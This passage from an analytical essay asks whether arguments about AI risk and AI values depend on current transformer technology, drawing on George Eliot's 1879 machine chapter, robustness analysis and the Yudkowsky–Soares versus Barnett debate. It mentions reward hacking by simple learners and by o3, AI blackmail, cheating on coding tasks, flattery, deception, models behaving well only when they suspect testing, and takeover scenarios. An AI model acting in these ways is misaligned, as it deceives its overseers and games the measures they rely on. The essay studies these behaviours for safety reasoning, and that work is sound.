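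His reply is sound, but it doesn't show that C is true. Weisberg accepts that the method doesn't confirm anything by itself. He thinks it identifies conditional claims, which are credible because the same kind of mathematics has already described similar systems well.

In 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued that existing defences of the method rely on learning tautologies, which are true by logic alone and can't change a perfect reasoner's beliefs. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real people don't know all the consequences of their assumptions, so they learn something when they derive a result without an assumption they suspected it depended on. This seems right, and it applies to arguments about AI too. Anyone who had assumed that the argument about values needed the transformer would learn something from finding out that it doesn't.

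### Could somebody have made the argument in 1879?

In 1879 the novelist George Eliot published *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, which includes a chapter-long conversation about machines replacing people. *AI Doomerism in 1879* reprints the chapter and points out how closely it resembles modern worries about AI.

The narrator, Theophrastus, has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He has also heard of a machine that draws correct conclusions, and expects somebody to improve it until it can find true premises as well. His friend Trost replies that people have to build machines, supply them and interpret their results: "When we cease, they cease." Theophrastus isn't convinced:

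1. Trost himself says that machines will need less attention as they improve.
2. A machine might eventually feed, repair and reproduce itself, whether or not anybody intended this.
3. People would meanwhile have less to do, and would grow weaker.
4. Natural selection would then favour the machines, and people would die out.

He adds that the machines could do all this without being conscious.

In *Artificial Intelligence: George Eliot, Ernst Kapp, and the Projections of Character*, the literary scholar Helen Small (2020) says the coin-weighing machine was real. She reads the chapter as a parody in which both men reason badly. Theophrastus goes too quickly from a machine that does one job to machines that do everything, and from processes nobody understands to claims about what they "must" cause. At the end of the chapter, he says that nobody really holds his premises. Small thinks Eliot was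 better at predicting how people would argue about technology than at predicting the technology.

The chapter is still useful for separating claims that depend on the technology of its time from those that don't. Trost's claim that machines can't do without people generalized from the machines of 1879 to all later ones. The idea that a more capable competitor could displace people if it could sustain itself doesn't depend on coin scales. Other details belong to the period, such as a parliament of machines whose members discharge electric currents at one another.

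Commenters on *AI Doomerism in 1879* disagreed about what the resemblance proves. One argued that if somebody could foresee the main worry in the 19th century, technical facts about deep learning are probably not what convinces most people that disaster is likely. The real reason would be more philosophical, such as a sense that artificial life is bad in itself. Another replied that Leonardo da Vinci tried to design a flying machine without really understanding aerodynamics, but the Wright brothers could still have had technical reasons to expect theirs to fly. This commenter added that the same objection would work against optimists, because people in the 19th century could equally have said that tools always serve their owners.

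The first reader's point is about people who think disaster is likely, not just possible, and this distinction settles much of the dispute. Suppose someone gives disaster a 5 percent chance based on arguments available in 1879, then a 95 percent chance after studying deep learning. The odds have risen from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361, and only the newer evidence can account for that. But if the old arguments had already convinced this person that the chance was 95 percent, deep learning isn't the main reason for the belief, however often they mention it.

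The argument that pretraining gives models human values does worse on this test. The idea that a machine could learn from people is old, since Turing suggested in 1950 building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. But the argument also claims that a machine will pick up people's values as a by-product of predicting their text, and people came to believe this because of language models. This suggests that the argument depends on today's technology, but doesn't prove it. Carnot worked out his limit on efficiency by studying steam engines, and it applies to all heat engines.

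### Animals, people and firms

If a property appears in things that have little else in common, it probably doesn't come from one technology. One example is pursuing a measure instead of the aim behind it. A reader's comment on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) describes two early cases. In 1998 researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 2004 a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to drive back and forth along one straight section.

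Neither learner used a transformer or learned from human text. People do similar things. An employee whose bonus depends on short phone calls might hang up on difficult customers, and a firm can meet a sales target by selling to people who will never pay. So the claim that goal-seekers exploit the gap between what is measured and what is intended passes this test easily.

Good comparisons are harder to find for the argument about values. Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, compare training to a child's upbringing. They argue that a child raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will almost certainly think so too, and conclude, "You do get what you train for." S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, objects that this isn't true of sex outside marriage. The lending example mainly concerns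 belief, but the argument about AI also requires values to control behaviour when there is something to gain. "What you train for" is also ambiguous. The late version of o3 did what its training rewarded, which wasn't what its developers would have wanted from an honest assistant.

A cat can live with a family for years without adopting its morals, and a parrot can copy the family's words without adopting its morals either. So exposure to people isn't enough. A learner may also need to want to be like the people around it, as children seem to. Pretraining doesn't require such a desire, as Byrnes pointed out, but no animal learns this way, so we can't tell from animals whether pretraining can pass on human morals.

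Evolution is a more controversial comparison. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it is hard to predict what a trained AI will want, just as it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that people would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that learning in a brain is a closer comparison, because natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network. A reader of their essay replied that training adjusts the weights by a simple rule, which could fit into DNA. The reply is partly persuasive, because a developer who can change every weight still may not know which changes would make a model honest.

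A comparison with another mind is only as good as the reason to think it resembles AI in the relevant way. These cases also aren't fully independent, because evolution shaped both people and other animals, and firms are made of people.

### Repeating experiments on other architectures

A reasoner can work out that an argument doesn't mention transformers, but not whether other networks would really behave like them. Somebody has to build the other networks and compare them. Ideally, the researcher changes one feature while keeping the others the same. For example, four small models might keep their promises this often when breaking them would earn a higher score (the numbers are invented):

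| | Learned from text by people | Learned from text by bargaining programs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 80% | 22% |
| LSTM | 76% | 20% |

Changing the architecture shifts the result by at most 4 percentage points, while changing the data shifts it by 56 to 58. From results like these, the researcher could conclude that honesty in such models depends mainly on the data.

*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes three ways to vary a scientific model: changing its numbers, changing one of its assumptions, or rebuilding it with a different technique. For AI, these might mean training a larger network, adding reinforcement learning, or using another kind of learning machine. Rebuilding with a different technique arguably gives the best support because the two versions have less in common, but successful examples are hard to find. One is the result about pesticides,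 which also appeared when Weisberg and a colleague simulated individual animals instead of whole populations.

Failing to reproduce a result can be even more useful. Houkes and colleagues describe a simulation of how scientists share information and choose between theories. Other researchers could not reproduce its result using a simulation in which the scientists exchange arguments, and this helped them identify the assumptions responsible for the difference. The experiments on reward-seeking would likewise be more informative if someone worked out why the effect appeared in o3 but not in Olmo 3.

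However, models with new architectures are often small and weak, so a difference in behaviour may come from their size or ability. Researchers also can't experiment on an architecture that nobody has invented.

### Writing down what would change the conclusion

Writing down in advance which technical changes would undermine an argument makes it harder for its defenders to decide later that it never depended on the old technology, or for its critics to decide that it did. Somebody who relies on the argument about values might write: "I will stop relying on it if a leading developer uses more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and the new models lie more often when they benefit from lying." Another person could check whether those conditions had been met, which would be hard to do with a vague promise to reconsider "if AI changes fundamentally". The experiments on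 o3 already give some reason for concern about the second condition, though the versions tested had no safety training.

Organisations can use a method called assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army and described in a 1993 report. Planners go through a plan and look for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change were it false, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false during the life of the plan. For a company that relies on pretraining to give its models good values, the assumption that computers will have electricity is load-bearing but not very vulnerable. The assumption that they will run transformers is vulnerable but, for this purpose, not load-bearing. The planners can therefore concentrate on assumptions like the one in this example:

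| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Load-bearing, vulnerable assumption | Models keep the values they learn in pretraining |
| Signpost (a sign that the assumption is failing) | Models become less honest as reinforcement learning continues |
| Shaping action (to keep the assumption true) | Limit training that rewards results alone |
| Hedging action (in case it fails anyway) | Study how to give good values to AI that doesn't imitate people |

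The method goes further than a written prediction by giving people something to do. But planners can't monitor an assumption they haven't noticed, and a signpost might appear too late to act on. A company that wants to continue with its plan also has an incentive to choose signposts it will never see.

### How much confidence is left

Once a reasoner knows that a claim depends on technology, the next step is to work out how much to believe it overall. Suppose the claim is 90 percent likely to be true of advanced AI that develops from language models and 40 percent likely to be true of any other kind. If there is a 70 percent chance that advanced AI will develop from language models, then

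overall confidence = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75

These inputs are only illustrative, but they show a common mistake. A person who has studied only language models might say "90 percent" when the answer should be 75. The result also depends on numbers that people seldom state:

| Chance that advanced AI develops from language models | Claim is true if it does | Claim is true if it doesn't | Overall |
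|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 70% | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| 70% | 100% | 40% | 82% |

In the last row, researchers have become certain that the claim is true of language models and their successors, but their overall confidence is only 82 percent. They could get the same improvement by raising their confidence about other kinds of AI from 40 percent to about 63 percent. That might be easier if hardly anybody has studied those other kinds, or if research on language models transfers to them.

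The 40 percent figure is an average of cases that may differ widely. For instance, there might be a 20 percent chance of a hybrid system, where the claim is 55 percent likely to hold, and a 10 percent chance of a brain-like one, where it is 10 percent likely. The overall figure would still be 75 percent, but someone who learned that a brain-like AI was coming should lower their estimate to 10 percent.

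If a claim doesn't depend on technology, its probability is the same in both cases, so the calculation doesn't change it. This makes very general arguments attractive.

### The cost of generality

An argument can fit every technology because it is so vague. The claim that something more capable than people might displace them was as reasonable in 1879 as it is now, but it leaves out how likely this is and what would happen first. Levins described a similar trade-off between precision and generality in biology, where each detail that makes a model more precise excludes some cases. But a claim can be both general and precise. Carnot's limit applies to all heat engines and gives an exact number, so a single engine that exceeded it would prove him wrong.

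Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that a superintelligence trained by methods like today's will have strange goals and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues called this theory unfalsifiable. They argue that a theory about how training works should also predict something about weaker systems, because otherwise nobody can test it before anyone builds a superintelligence.

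Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of alien goals, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the examples fit human-like goals better than alien ones. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be trying to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

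S.K. answers that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so even a model with terrible goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, good behaviour is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Suppose their theory gives a 90 percent chance that nobody would have caught a model plotting by now, and a more optimistic theory gives 99 percent. The fact that nobody has should then lower the odds of their theory relative to the optimistic one by only about 9 percent. S.K. also disputes that all the bad behaviour is human-like, citing GPT-4o's obsession with spirals.

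Another reader thought alien goals were a distraction, since a person with ordinary selfish goals would also be dangerous if they became superintelligent. This is a good point, but it shifts the argument from alien goals to extreme power. It also makes the argument about pretraining less comforting, because an AI with roughly human values could still be a disaster if it became far more powerful than everyone else.

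Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares say that if both sides expect weak systems to behave well and disagree only about superintelligence, then the critics' optimistic prediction is just as untested as the pessimistic one. That is fair, but it doesn't support near certainty of disaster, because both sides should be less confident if neither can test its prediction.

Barnett and colleagues have some evidence for their view. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became much easier to control as the company found problems and fixed them. They expect this to continue because AI will pass through many levels of power on the way to superintelligence. They compare AI at the middle levels to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't easily take over the world. Their argument also follows the three-step pattern. It assumes that serious problems will appear while people can still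 correct them, which would be false if a model behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

Each side could make its view easier to test by being more specific. Yudkowsky and Soares could predict how often models will deceive their developers after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and Barnett and colleagues could say what rate of deception would change their minds. These predictions would cover fewer kinds of AI than the original arguments, but researchers could check them before anyone builds a superintelligence.
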